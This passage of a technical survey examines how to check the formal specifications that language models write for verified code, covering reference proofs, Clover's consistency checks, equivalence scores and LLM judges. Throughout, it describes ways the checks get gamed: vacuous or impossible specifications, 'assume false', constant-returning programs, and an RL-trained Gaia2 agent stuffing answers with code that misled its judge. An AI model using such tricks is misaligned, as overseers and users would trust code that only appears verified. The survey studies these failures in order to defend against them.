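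### Comparing with a reference specification

*Re:Form* uses a reference specification instead of mutants. The model earns the final part of its reward if Dafny can prove that its specification S implies the reference R:

S → R

This means S is at least as strong as R, so S rejects everything R rejects. For `Max`, the full specification implies the weak one, but not the reverse. The proof covers every possible output, which no finite set of mutants can do. The code must also verify against S, so the model cannot earn the reward with `ensures false`.

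The reward can be no stricter than the reference specification. One program in SpecRL's evaluation searches a list for an item with a given name and returns `found`. The reference specification requires a matching item to exist whenever `found` is true, but places no condition on the result when `found` is false, so a program that always returned false would satisfy it.

A model trained with a reward like *Re:Form*'s added that `found` must be true if the first item matches. The resulting specification already implied the reference, so the reward did not encourage the model to cover the other items. It rejected five of the eight mutants, compared with two for the reference. The model trained with SpecRL's reward wrote a specification requiring `found` to be true exactly when some item matches, which rejected all eight.

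Across the contest programs, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with the reference-based reward rejected 17.6% of mutants on a single attempt, slightly less than before that training. This measure favors SpecRL, which trained its model to reject mutants. But SpecRL's model also did better on the measure that the reference-based reward targeted, producing a specification that implied the reference 5.9% of the time, compared with 3.0% for the model trained with that reward.

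### Requiring proof of equivalence

*CLEVER* (2025) demands an implication in both directions. The benchmark contains 161 of the HumanEval problems, adapted for Lean. A model reads an English description and writes a specification S, and the evaluation then requires a Lean proof that S is equivalent to the reference R:

S ↔ R

The model's code has to meet a specification only after that. The benchmark deliberately uses specifications that Lean cannot evaluate by computation, so they cannot be run on test cases. A successful proof is better evidence than any set of tests because it shows that S and R agree on every output, so if R expresses what the user wanted, S does too.

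A failed proof is much harder to interpret. S may be wrong, the reference may be wrong, or S and R may be equivalent but the model cannot prove it. The English description may also allow two readings, as "return the largest element" does when the array is empty. One specification could exclude empty arrays, and another could require −1 for them. Both are defensible, but they are not equivalent, so the scoring would reject whichever one the reference author did not choose.

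*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of CLEVER, found evidence of many such false rejections. It judged 98.8% of Claude's specifications arguably valid, but on the part of the benchmark it had verified as correct, only 81.3% also passed the equivalence scoring. The difference between these percentages is not a false rejection rate, because the first matches 159 of all 161 problems, while the second excludes problems with defects in the benchmark itself.

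Most of the failures seem to have come from valid specifications without a proof of equivalence. If only two specifications in the whole benchmark were invalid, they can account for few of the 18.7% that failed on the correct part. This conclusion depends on how generous the auditors were in calling a specification "arguably valid", a judgment that the kernel cannot check.

Proofs of equivalence are sometimes easy to find. In *SPECGUARD*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) had a model write specifications for 187 tasks from VERINA, a Lean benchmark with human-written references. Lean's `grind` tactic, which searches for a proof automatically, proved 180 of them (96.3%) equivalent to the reference. The other seven could be wrong or merely unproved. A reference can therefore work well for short, precisely described tasks, but someone has to write a correct one for each task.

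### Missing tests and wrong tests

Testing a specification doesn't require writing a reference, but a weak specification can still pass every test. Suppose a specification accepts 5% of the wrong outputs that a tester might choose. If the tester picks n of them independently, the specification will reject them all with probability 0.95ⁿ. That is 54% for 12 tests, which is about the average in SpecRL, and 6% for 55, the average number of wrong outputs in Verus-SpecGym. *VeriScale* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks overestimate how well models write specifications because their test cases are too few and too weak.

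Adding tests exposes a weak specification only if some of them try a wrong output that the specification accepts. For example, the sorting specification from the AlphaVerus section allows a program to drop duplicates. It rejects any mutant that puts elements out of order, adds a new value or removes a value completely. Only a mutant that changes the number of repeats, such as 1, 2 in place of 1, 2, 2, would expose the weakness.

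The tests can also be wrong. An output mutant differs from the program's output but may still be correct. Suppose a task asks for any position at which 20 occurs in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, and the reference program returns 1. Position 3 is also correct. If a tester uses it as a mutant, a faithful specification loses points for accepting it, while one that wrongly requires the first occurrence gains points for rejecting it.

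SpecRL is vulnerable to this problem because it treats every output except the program's own as wrong. Its completeness score measures how closely a specification describes the code, not whether the code does what the user wanted. Agarwal and colleagues avoid the problem by using Codeforces's answer checkers, which can accept more than one correct answer.

Biyani and Dvijotham's SPECGUARD looks for tests that contradict a task's description. They built it for ordinary coding tasks, where a wrong test can lead an agent to cheat, but a wrong test could also distort a formal specification's score. One agent reads the description and the existing code, without seeing the tests, and writes the intended behavior as an executable Lean specification. Another agent translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects the two. If the specification's result differs from the one a test requires, Lean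 can certify the conflict.

The researchers tried this on SWE-bench, a collection of software repair tasks from GitHub, after altering the tests to contradict the task descriptions. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SPECGUARD detected a conflict in 57.0% of the altered tasks and certified it in 51.1%. It wrongly reported no conflict in 8.1% and was inconclusive in the remaining 34.9%. It also reported a conflict in 6.0% of the unaltered tasks.

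A certificate proves only that the Lean translations of the description and the test conflict, and a model wrote both translations. When the researchers examined 60 certificates from four models, they judged 52 of the translations faithful, two weak and six spurious. SPECGUARD did less well on 22 real conflicts collected from GitHub, where it detected nine, missed one and reached no conclusion on the other twelve.

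## Can a specification be checked when no tests or reference exist?

Testing a specification requires known right and wrong outputs, and proving it equivalent to a reference requires a trusted reference. A new task may have neither. A system can still use consistency checking, which means collecting several descriptions of the same program and rejecting the set if they disagree. If a specification and an English description contradict each other, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

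*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach for verified code from language models. It does not assume that any of its descriptions is correct. AlphaVerus also compares two descriptions, but one of them is an existing Dafny program that it can treat as correct.

### Six checks on three artifacts

Clover works with code, a docstring and annotations. The docstring is a short English description of what the program does. The annotations are the preconditions and postconditions. Clover treats loop invariants and assertions as part of the code.

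Each pair of artifacts must agree in both directions, which requires six checks. Dafny does one by verifying the code against the annotations. For the other five, a language model, GPT-4, is given one artifact and writes a second from it, and Clover compares the result with the original version of that second artifact.

For example, one program's docstring is "Returns the maximum value m present in the array a." From this docstring and the method's signature, GPT-4 wrote annotations requiring a non-empty array and a result that is at least as large as every element and equal to one of them. GPT-4 wrote the precondition as `a.Length > 0`, where the original had `a.Length >= 1`. Dafny proved the two sets of annotations equivalent, so this check passed.

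Clover compares each type of artifact differently. For annotations, it uses Dafny to try to prove that the preconditions are equivalent and then that the postconditions are. For code, it runs both versions on five inputs and checks the new version's outputs against the original's, so it needs no known answers. For docstrings, it uses GPT-4 to judge whether they describe the same behavior. Clover accepts a program only if all six checks pass.

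### What Clover accepted and rejected

Sun and colleagues wrote 60 textbook programs in Dafny, checked them by hand and made four faulty versions of each. The first had a wrong docstring, the second had weakened annotations, the third had a weakened docstring and weakened annotations, and the fourth had changed code and annotations, neither of which matched the docstring. Dafny verified all 240 faulty versions.

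With one attempt at each check, Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs (75%). With ten attempts, where one success was enough to pass a check, it accepted 52 (87%). It accepted none of the faulty versions in either case. That is a good result, but with no false acceptances among 60 programs of one kind, the true rate of false acceptance could still be nearly 5%.

The results for individual checks show where this strictness comes from. The figures below are for ten attempts:

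| Check | Method of comparison | Correct programs that passed | Weakened annotations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code against annotations | Dafny verifies the code | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Code rebuilt from annotations | Outputs on five inputs | 57 of 60 | 16 of 60 |
| Annotations rebuilt from docstring | Dafny proves equivalence | 53 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Docstring rebuilt from annotations | GPT-4's judgment | 60 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
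| Docstring rebuilt from code | GPT-4's judgment | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Code rebuilt from docstring | Outputs on five inputs | 56 of 60 | 4 of 60 |

Sun and colleagues included the second check to catch annotations that are too trivial, but it caught only about a quarter of the weakened ones, probably because GPT-4 guessed the intended program. If a postcondition requires only a result at least as large as every element, a cooperative programmer will still write a method that finds the maximum. Sun and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 could sometimes write the right code from incomplete annotations, and replaced the method names with generic ones to make guessing harder. AlphaVerus's exploit model avoids this problem because it is prompted to write a trivial program instead of a sensible one.

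Rebuilding the annotations from the docstring caught all 60 weakened versions. The check is strict because Dafny has to prove equivalence. It also rejected seven correct programs, more than any other check, because GPT-4 often got Dafny's syntax wrong and Dafny could not always prove two postconditions equivalent when they were.

Clover also found mistakes that nobody had planted. Sun and colleagues ran it on MBPP-DFY-50, a collection of 50 Dafny programs that other researchers had translated by hand from Python. They excluded 17 programs, 15 of which used helper functions that Clover could not handle. Clover accepted 24 of the remaining 33. On inspection, six of the nine it rejected had real defects and the other three were false rejections.

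One of the defective programs is meant to report whether one list occurs inside another. Its only postcondition has the form `true <== P`, which means "if P, then true" and holds whatever P is. Dafny verified the program even though the method's last line sets the result to false, so the method never reports a match.

Sun and colleagues also tested Clover on code that GPT-4 wrote. For each of the 60 docstrings, GPT-4 made 20 attempts to write both code and annotations. At least one attempt was correct for 41 tasks. Clover accepted a correct attempt for 39 of them and never accepted an incorrect one. This test is better evidence for practical use than the one with planted faults, because the mistakes were the model's own, but the tasks were simple and people had written the docstrings.

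### Proving that a specification allows only one result

Clover's strictest check depends on GPT-4 translating the docstring correctly. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEquivBench*, compare the code and specification directly, using only Dafny. Let P be the precondition, Q the postcondition and f(x) the code's result for input x. A program earns their equivalence score if Dafny can prove two statements for every input x and every possible result y:

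P(x) → Q(x, f(x))

P(x) ∧ Q(x, y) → y = f(x)

The first statement is ordinary verification. The second says that the specification permits no result except the one the code returns. To check it, a program generates a second Dafny method. For `Max` with its full specification, the method would look like this:

```
method CheckMax(a: int, b: int)
{
  var other: int := *;
  assume other >= a && other >= b;
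  assume other == a || other == b;
  var c := Max(a, b);
  assert c == other;
}
```

The symbol `*` gives `other` an arbitrary value, and the two `assume` statements limit it to values that satisfy the postconditions. At the call to `Max`, Dafny uses only the postconditions, so `c` and `other` are subject to the same constraints. Dafny can prove them equal only if the postconditions allow a single result for each input. The first proof showed that the code's result satisfies the postconditions, so that single result must be the code's.

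If the postcondition is always true, such as `c >= a || c < a`, the final assertion fails because `c` could be 0 and `other` could be 7. A weak postcondition fails in the same way. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a binary search that should return a key's position in a sorted array, or −1 if the key is absent. A postcondition that only requires the result to lie between −1 and the last position would allow −1, 0, 1 and 2 for a three-element array, whatever the key.

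The score catches vacuous postconditions without tests, a reference or a language model. It does not catch every spoiled version of `Max`, though, as working through them shows:

| Version of `Max` | Code meets specification | Only one result allowed | Earns the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specification, correct body | Proved | Proved | Yes |
| Always-true postcondition, returns 0 | Proved | Not proved | No |
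| Impossible precondition, returns 0 | Proved | Proved | Yes |
| Full specification, returns 0 after `assume false` | Proved | Proved | Yes |
| Postcondition `c == 0`, returns 0 | Proved | Proved | Yes |

The impossible precondition passes because the generated method assumes it too, and anything follows from a contradiction. The `assume false` passes because it is inside the body of `Max`, which the second proof does not cover. Zeng and colleagues state that the score has no false positives, but this holds only if something else rules out both tricks. Clover would catch the impossible precondition by comparing the preconditions with ones rebuilt from the docstring.

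The specification in the last version uses no trick and completely and accurately describes a program that always returns 0. Comparing the code with the specification cannot reject this version, because the two agree.

For this reason, Zeng and colleagues add a second step, in which one language model, Grok 4, translates the specification back into English and another, Claude Sonnet 4, compares the translation with the user's request. They prompt Grok to think of the smallest program that would satisfy the specification and to describe the problem that program solves. A weak specification should therefore produce a description of a trivial task.

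In one example, the task was to check a visitor's route through a museum and return one of four messages, such as "VALID". Claude wrote a specification that only required the result to be one of the four. Grok described a program that meets this specification by approving every route.

### Model results on VeriEquivBench

The benchmark contains 2,389 problems. Zeng and colleagues converted 2,174 of them from LeetCode, a site for practicing programming. Claude wrote the other 215 from random combinations of topics, so that models could not have seen them in training.

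Three models from 2025 received English descriptions of the new problems and had four attempts at each. None of Claude Sonnet 4's solutions passed both steps of the evaluation, although it had solved 75.8% of the Clover benchmark. GPT-5 had the highest rate of equivalent code and specifications, at 2.65%. Even these successes were often simplified programs that did not do what the user wanted, like the version of `Max` that returns 0. Rewarding equivalence may therefore encourage models to write programs that are simple enough to specify completely.

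These rates are a poor guide to what current models can do. They also combine several kinds of failure, including syntax errors, unfinished proofs and weak specifications.

### Tasks with more than one right answer

Requiring a specification to allow only one result works for functions such as `Max`, but many tasks have several correct answers. For example, a faithful specification for finding any occurrence of a number in a list must allow every position where the number occurs, so it could not receive the equivalence score. Clover has the same restriction, and Sun and colleagues excluded two programs from MBPP-DFY-50 because the programs' docstrings did not determine a unique output.

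Zeng and colleagues tried the equivalence score on the same 50 programs, and 14 failed. Some failures exposed real mistakes. For example, one method should return the last position of a number in a sorted array, or −1 if the number is absent. Its loop stopped before the final element, so searching [5] for 5 returned −1. Dafny had accepted the method because its postcondition always allowed −1.

Other failures are harder to count as defects. In one program, a method collects the even numbers from an array. Its postconditions require the result to contain every even number in the array and no other numbers. For the array [2, 4], they allow both [2, 4] and [4, 2]. Zeng and colleagues treat the missing order as an ambiguity, but a user who doesn't care about order would accept either result. The postconditions also allow [2, 2, 4], which that user might not want, so rejecting the specification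 could be right for a different reason.

Some repairs added details of the code to the specification that the task doesn't require. For example, one method searches an array for the first odd number and returns two values, `found` and `index`. If there is no odd number, `found` is false and a caller has no reason to look at `index`. To earn the score, Zeng and colleagues added a postcondition that `index` must equal the array's length in this case, because the code happens to leave that value there. A program that returned 0 instead would be just as useful but would now fail verification.

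Two other repairs added a postcondition that an array keeps its length. Dafny arrays cannot change length, so the original specifications already did not allow it. The failures probably came from the way the generated check represents the final array.

Zeng and colleagues also scored whole benchmarks. In DafnySynthesis (which includes the 50 programs above), 76% of programs passed, compared with 61% in Clover's benchmark and 43% in DafnyBench. They interpret the failures as a serious quality problem in the specifications. The examples above suggest that some of these specifications are weak, but that others are sound and fail because they allow more than one result or because the check can't handle them.

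A less strict test could compare two results while ignoring differences that don't matter for the task, such as the order of items in a list. Somebody would have to decide which differences matter for each task, and neither the code nor the specification contains that information.

### When all the descriptions share a mistake

Consistency checking detects disagreement, so it misses any error that appears in every description. For instance, if the code, docstring and annotations for a maximum function all omit the empty array, the check will not detect the omission. Sun and colleagues acknowledged this limit, but they expected such errors to be rare and had found none in their experiments.

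Their mathematical analysis shows how much depends on that expectation. For a single check that rebuilds one artifact from another, they bound the probability R of accepting a mismatched pair:

R ≤ c₀ + (1 − c₀)(1 − p + p·u)

Here c₀ is the probability that the model's most likely output is the mismatched artifact, p is the probability that the model rarely departs from its most likely output, and u is an upper limit on how often it then produces any particular alternative. Even in the best case, with p = 1 and u = 0, the bound is c₀. Repeating the check cannot lower the bound, because the model will keep producing the same wrong answer.

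Sun and colleagues assume that c₀ is close to zero. This is reasonable for their planted faults, since GPT-4 would seldom reproduce an annotation that a person had deliberately weakened. It is less reasonable when GPT-4 wrote the original annotation, because it may misread the docstring the same way twice. AlphaVerus's comparison model has the same risk.

In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the code and specification pass the equivalence test because they share a mistake. The task was to count the ways of arranging N players in a tournament bracket. The generated code returned 2ᴺ⁻¹, and its postcondition required that value, but this is the number of ways the matches could turn out once the players are in place. For three players the formula gives 4, but there are six ways to assign them to the three places, or three if swapping two opponents makes no difference. The code also passed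 85% of the unit tests that a model had generated along with it, so adding tests from the same source would not have been a reliable safeguard.

Zeng and colleagues report that their second step caught this mistake, and Claude gave the translation a score of 5 out of 100. However, the printed explanation is about a ski resort's revenues, not tournament brackets. The explanation for the museum example compares the translation with a problem about mountain elevations. Perhaps the researchers pasted the wrong text into the appendix, but as printed, neither verdict shows that the comparison worked.

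Translating a specification back into English can also hide an error. For the museum task, Zeng and colleagues present a stronger specification that they generated from the description before writing any code. The visitor must pass certain checkpoints in a given order, say A, B, C. The specification examines the checkpoints in pairs and requires some visit to the earlier one to come before some visit to the later one. The route B, A, C, B satisfies this for all three pairs:

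- A before B, using the second visit to B
- B before C, using the first visit to B
- A before C

The visitor never passes A, B and C in that order, so the specification accepts an invalid route. The uniqueness proof would not expose this mistake, because the specification still allows exactly one result for every input.

To test the second step, Zeng and colleagues removed this specification's conditions about which rooms are connected. Claude noticed the omission and gave a score of 30. But Grok had translated the faulty checkpoint rule as a requirement that the route contain the whole sequence of checkpoints, which is what the task intended. Because the translation corrected the error, Claude judged the checkpoint logic to be identical and missed the fault in the specification.

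### Adding tests from outside

Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, checked generated programs with outside tests rather than relying on agreement between a model's own outputs. Their dataset, NL2VC-60, contains 60 problems from the UVa Online Judge, a programming competition site, with Dafny solutions that they wrote by hand. The tests came from uDebug, a site where competitive programmers share difficult inputs and can look up the accepted outputs. Because these tests come from people who had no part in generating the code, they are unlikely to repeat a model's misunderstanding.

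One of the problems is to count the whole numbers x from 0 to L for which ax² + bx + c is divisible by d. If a model wrote a postcondition that only required the count to be between 0 and L + 1, a program that always returns 0 would pass verification. A single test could show that the program is wrong. For example, with a = 0, b = 1, c = 0, d = 2 and L = 4, the right answer is 3, because 0, 2 and 4 are divisible by 2.

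Erfan and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on 11 randomly chosen problems. The best, Gemma 4 31B, produced verified programs for ten of them when it could use Dafny's error messages to repair its code. The researchers report "several instances" in which a model passed verification with a weak specification and then failed the uDebug tests, sometimes by returning a constant. They do not say how many. It is unclear whether the ten successes include such programs, because the paper defines success as Dafny's acceptance but says elsewhere that verified methods had to pass the tests.

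The uDebug tests run the code without checking the specification, so they cannot by themselves rule out success through empty postconditions, although Erfan and colleagues argue that they did. A correct `Max` with the postcondition `true` would pass both Dafny and uDebug. The researchers covered this case by reading the postconditions of all the verified methods, which is practical for 11 problems but not for thousands. They could instead have tested each postcondition on uDebug's outputs and on mutated versions of those outputs.

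## How far can a language model be trusted as the reviewer?

Erfan and colleagues ended up reading the postconditions themselves. Mechanical checks can find bypasses and tests can expose weak specifications, but only a person or a language model can judge whether a specification matches a request written in ordinary language.

Even a short formal statement can be hard to judge. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, give an example about real n × n matrices. The original claim is that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Their agent's Lean version repeats these conditions almost word for word. But when a matrix has no inverse, Lean's mathematical library sets its inverse to zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition without containing the identity, so the Lean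 statement is false. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the statement's faithfulness 10 out of 10, and GPT-5.2 rated it 6. Three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

### Error rates on labelled statements

To measure a judge's accuracy, researchers need statements whose correctness they already know. *CriticLean* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) paired 500 mathematical problems with Lean statements, half correct and half wrong. People checked all the pairs except 50 wrong ones that did not compile.

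Zhang and colleagues tested two judges together, accepting a statement only if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded it at least 9. Three blinded reviewers then labelled Lean statements that Aristotle had written for textbook claims. Of these statements, 53 compiled.

Two other studies used labels that did not depend on human judgment of each case. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) took correct and faulty Dafny contracts from the Clover benchmark and rewrote some of the correct ones in ways that Dafny could prove equivalent, so that a judge could not score well just by noticing edits. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own Verus specifications and compared its verdicts with the results of executable tests.

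| Judge | Items judged | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Peng and colleagues) | 500 Lean statements | 150 of 250 (60%) | 11 of 250 (4%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Peng and colleagues) | The same 500 | 43 of 250 (17%) | 11 of 250 (4%) |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro together (Zhang and colleagues) | 53 Lean statements | 2 of 6 | 3 of 47 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Amster and colleagues) | 362 Dafny contracts | About 12% of 182 | 20% of 180 |
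| GPT-5.3-Codex (Agarwal and colleagues) | 527 Verus specifications | 49 of 191 (26%) | 26 of 336 (8%) |

These rates are not a fair way to rank the judges, because some sets of errors are harder to spot than others. For instance, Peng and colleagues included compiler messages with the 50 statements that failed to compile. If Gemini rejected all of those, it accepted 43 of the other 200 wrong statements, or 21.5%.

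A judge can have high precision, meaning that most of the statements it accepts are right, and still accept a large share of the wrong statements it sees. Zhang and colleagues report that 44 of the 46 statements their judges accepted were right, a precision of 95.7%. The other two were among only six wrong statements that compiled, so the judges accepted a third of the wrong statements. Precision was high mainly because Aristotle made few mistakes.

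Six errors are too few for a reliable rate, but Zhang and colleagues' audits of their own agent give a better estimate. One expert found three errors in a sample of 70 accepted statements, which suggests about six errors among all 131. Three reviewers also checked all 67 compiled statements that the judges had rejected and found 54 wrong. The judges therefore missed about 9% of the errors and rejected about 9% of the correct statements.

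Published rates can be too optimistic if researchers tune the judge on the cases they use to measure it. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) warns that its agreement rates are in-sample because the researchers finalized the judge's prompt after measuring them.

### What happens over many attempts

An error rate from a fixed test set gives the chance of a mistake on one candidate. A system that samples many candidates gives the reviewer many chances to make one. As an illustration, suppose that 1% of the candidates for a task are empty, meaning that they verify only because their specification is vacuous, and that the reviewer misses 5% of those. Over 256 independent candidates, the chance that at least one empty program gets through is

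1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.05)²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.12

Across 500 such tasks, the system would accept an empty program for about 60 of them.

Even if the reviewer's accuracy stays the same, empty programs make up a larger share of the accepted programs as good candidates become rarer, as in the first section's sampling example. Suppose the reviewer accepts 95% of good candidates, and every candidate that is neither good nor empty fails verification. Empty programs then make up about 0.5% of accepted programs if 10% of candidates are good, but 84% if only one in 10,000 is.

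Peng and colleagues tested a search of this kind, in which a 7-billion-parameter model kept writing Lean statements for a problem until one compiled and a specially trained judge approved it. People checked the results for a sample of 50 problems. Adding the judge to the compile check raised the share of correct results from 54% to 84%, which still left about one in six wrong.

In a separate run on 500 problems, the judge approved a statement for 63 problems after one attempt and for 264 after up to 200 attempts. Peng and colleagues do not report accuracy by number of attempts. Late approvals might well be less accurate, because the model probably rarely writes a correct statement for a problem that takes 100 attempts.

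### How feedback can teach a proposer to pass

The calculation for 256 candidates assumed that the proposer learns nothing from a rejection. But many systems, including AxDafny, return the reviewer's objections to the proposer. If the proposer can't solve the task, this feedback may help it write an empty answer that the reviewer accepts.

Suppose a model has to write both a program and its specification, and submits a postcondition that only requires the result to be non-negative. The reviewer objects that the postcondition never mentions the input. The model could then answer the objection without strengthening the specification, by adding a clause that compares the result with the input but is always true.

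Suppose the proposer submits an empty program four times, and the reviewer has a 5% chance of accepting the first one. If feedback makes no difference and the chance stays at 5%, the reviewer has a 19% chance of accepting at least one. If each rejection doubles the next program's chance of getting through, to 10%, 20% and 40%, the total rises to 59%. These figures are invented, but they show why testing a reviewer on single attempts is a poor guide to its reliability in a loop with feedback.

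Reinforcement learning can adapt a model to a judge even if the model never reads the judge's objections. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) observed this outside program verification, in *Gaia2*, which tests agents on everyday tasks in simulated phone apps, such as email and calendars. Its checker uses exact rules for details such as which email an agent answered, and a language model to judge free text.

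The researchers used this checker as the reward for training an agent. On search tasks, where the checker examines only the final answer, the agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code. In one example, the agent had to find the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user, but its reply contained template code for working out the answer in place of the contact's name. Such code misled the judge into accepting answers it should have rejected.

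Froger and colleagues then added a task-independent check on the answer's style, and they report that it stopped the exploit. An ordinary test set might never have revealed the weakness, because a model is unlikely to write such answers unless training rewards them.

### When judge and proposer share a mistake

A model that reviews its own work may repeat its own misreadings, as AlphaVerus's comparison model may have done with `calcR`.

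Agarwal and colleagues describe a specification error that a reviewer could easily miss. The task was to choose four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S the area. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a helper function to compare two rectangles by this measure but never used it in the postcondition, so the specification accepted any rectangle that the sticks could form. A reviewer that expects a comparison could see the helper function and assume that the postcondition uses it.

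It is unclear how much worse a model is at judging its own work. Measuring this for GPT-5.3-Codex would also require another model's verdicts on the same specifications.

Results from *CriticLean* suggest that a judge's errors are far from independent. For 236 of the 500 problems, the judge approved nothing in 200 attempts. If it had approved each wrong statement independently with a probability of 10%, there would have been a 99% chance of it approving at least one out of 50 wrong statements that compiled. Unless very few statements compiled, the judge must have consistently rejected some kinds of mistake, and it may accept other kinds just as consistently.

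### Several votes or a different model

The simplest remedy is to run the judge several times. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* runs its judge three times and rejects a statement if two of the verdicts are negative. Suppose a judge misses 5% of errors. If the misses are random and independent, the chance that at least two of three votes miss an error is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

If the judge's errors were independent, taking the majority of three votes would reduce the 12% risk over 256 candidates to about 2%. But if the judge always misses the same 5% of errors, three votes still miss 5%. The benefit of voting therefore has to be measured on the judge's real mistakes.

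A judge from another company may help with misunderstandings that one model repeats. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected only 17 of the 1,326 statements that GPT-5.2 accepted, leaving 1,309. Most of the accepted statements were probably right, so a good second judge would have agreed with most of them. But if the error rate the expert found, three in 70, applied to all 1,309, about 56 errors passed both judges. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating agreement between different models as independent confirmation.

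The choice of judge can matter more than adding a second one. Amster and colleagues scored each judge on their Dafny contracts by averaging the share of correct contracts it accepted and the share of faulty ones it rejected. With the same simple prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 69.0% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 91.4%.

### Hiding the request from one model

Amster and colleagues also tested a way to keep the request from influencing how a model reads the specification. Their tool, claimcheck, has one model translate the specification into English and another compare the translation with the request, as in the second step of VeriEquivBench's evaluation. The first model never sees the request, because a model that has just read "sort a list" may expect to find a sorting specification. When the researchers showed the first model the request, the share of errors the tool detected fell by 6 to 9 percentage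 points.

On Dafny, this method reduced false acceptances from about 12% to 5.5% and false rejections from 20% to 8.3%. Part of the gain came from better instructions, including a list of rewrites that don't change a contract's meaning. A single judge with that list accepted 7.7% of the faulty contracts and rejected about 14% of the correct ones.

The results for Lean were less reassuring. Compared with a single judge that had the same list, claimcheck reduced false rejections from about 30% to 13% but raised false acceptances from 4.1% to 11.6%. Its average score improved, but filtering many candidates with it would let nearly three times as many errors through. In most of these cases, the error was a mechanical change to a correct statement, such as a negation or a different number, so the rates may differ for errors that a model makes itself.

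The evidence for this remedy is also mixed across judges. In an earlier comparison that Amster and colleagues cite, translating Lean statements back into English worked worse than showing DeepSeek-V3 both texts. Amster and colleagues found that the remedy barely helped Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge they tried, although the second model in that test could also see the specification.

### Running fixed rules first

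A language model can make fewer mistakes as a reviewer when fixed rules handle some of the decisions. Froger and colleagues compared two versions of Gaia2's checker on 450 sequences of actions that people had labelled. When a language model made the whole decision, 53% of the sequences it accepted were correct. When fixed rules were combined with a model that judged flexible text, this rose to 99%, and the share of correct sequences that were accepted rose from 83% to 95%.

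This is the largest measured improvement of any remedy here, but it may not carry over to judging specifications, because Gaia2's rules compare an agent's actions with a known solution. A program verification system can use rules to protect a supplied specification or to detect bypasses, but it has no known solution to compare against when deciding whether a new specification matches a request.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) reports more modest failures in formal logic. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes rejected equivalent ways of writing a formula and missed six subtle errors, such as the substitution of one predicate for another. The researchers used a fixed rule instead of the judge to detect whether a theorem proved a conclusion or its negation.

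### Asking for evidence that a verifier can check

A judge's objection is more reliable if it comes with a counterexample, because nobody then has to trust the judge's general impression of the statement. For the Lean statement about matrices, the judge could name the set that contains only the zero matrix, and Lean could confirm that this set satisfies the conditions but not the conclusion.

In *ProofPatch*, Che, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable a similar kind of evidence is. Their tool automatically searches for counterexamples to a Lean statement, checks whether the theorem's hypotheses contradict each other, and removes them one at a time to see whether the theorem needs them. On 1,527 labelled statements, 88% to 96% of those flagged by evidence from Lean's kernel were unfaithful. Because the tool finds this evidence by automatic search, the result does not show how well a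 language model would do if it had to supply a counterexample with every objection.

Requiring the judge to give a counterexample mainly prevents false rejections. If the judge fails to find one, the statement may still be wrong. A theorem can also be true but weaker than intended, in which case it has no counterexample.

For a weak program specification, the judge could instead supply a mutated output that the specification accepts, and the verifier could confirm that it is accepted. A person or model still has to recognize that the output is wrong, but this is much easier than judging the whole specification.

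Access to a verifier can also help a judge find errors that people miss. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 review rejected Lean statements with Lean available, and then had GPT-6.1 Sol check each review. The two models found 47 of the 57 errors that a majority of human reviewers had identified. They also flagged four of the 12 statements that the majority considered faithful, and Lean confirmed that two of these were wrong. One was false because it omitted the condition a ≤ b.

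### Sending flagged cases to people

If people review only the statements that a judge rejects, they can correct its false rejections but not its false acceptances. The review of the 14 flagged specifications in AxDafny's benchmark had this limit. People also need to review a sample of the accepted statements, as Zhang and colleagues' expert did.

Reviewing only rejections also becomes less efficient as the proposer improves. Let e be the share of statements that are wrong, m the judge's rate of false acceptance and f its rate of false rejection. The share of rejected statements that are really wrong is

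e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

If a model misses 10% of wrong statements (m) and rejects 10% of correct ones (f), then 79% of its rejections are real errors when 30% of the statements are wrong. When only 1% are wrong, that share drops to 8%, and human reviewers spend most of their time on false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues saw signs of unreliable grading when GPT-5.2 judged statements by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 statements that compiled, but a review by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol classified only four of them as translation errors. Opus was partly reviewing its own work, so that count could be too low. However, Lean also proved nine pairs of statements equivalent even though GPT-5.2 had graded the two statements in each pair differently.

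Human labels are not perfectly reliable either. When three reviewers judged Aristotle's statements, each pair agreed on 76% to 91% of cases. *Beyond Gold Standards* (2025) compares its model judges with a single human expert. Using one expert keeps the standard consistent but can't reveal that expert's mistakes.

A person's approval can also go out of date. If an agent later changes a definition that an approved theorem uses, the theorem's meaning may change even though its text stays the same. ProofPatch stores a fingerprint of each approved statement and the definitions it depends on, and flags the statement for a new review when any of them changes in meaning. Che and colleagues tested this on 229 pairs of successive versions of Lean's mathematical library, using 12,898 simulated approvals. The tool sent 118 back for review. The text-based methods they tried either missed at least 38 of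 those or sent back at least 13 times as many.
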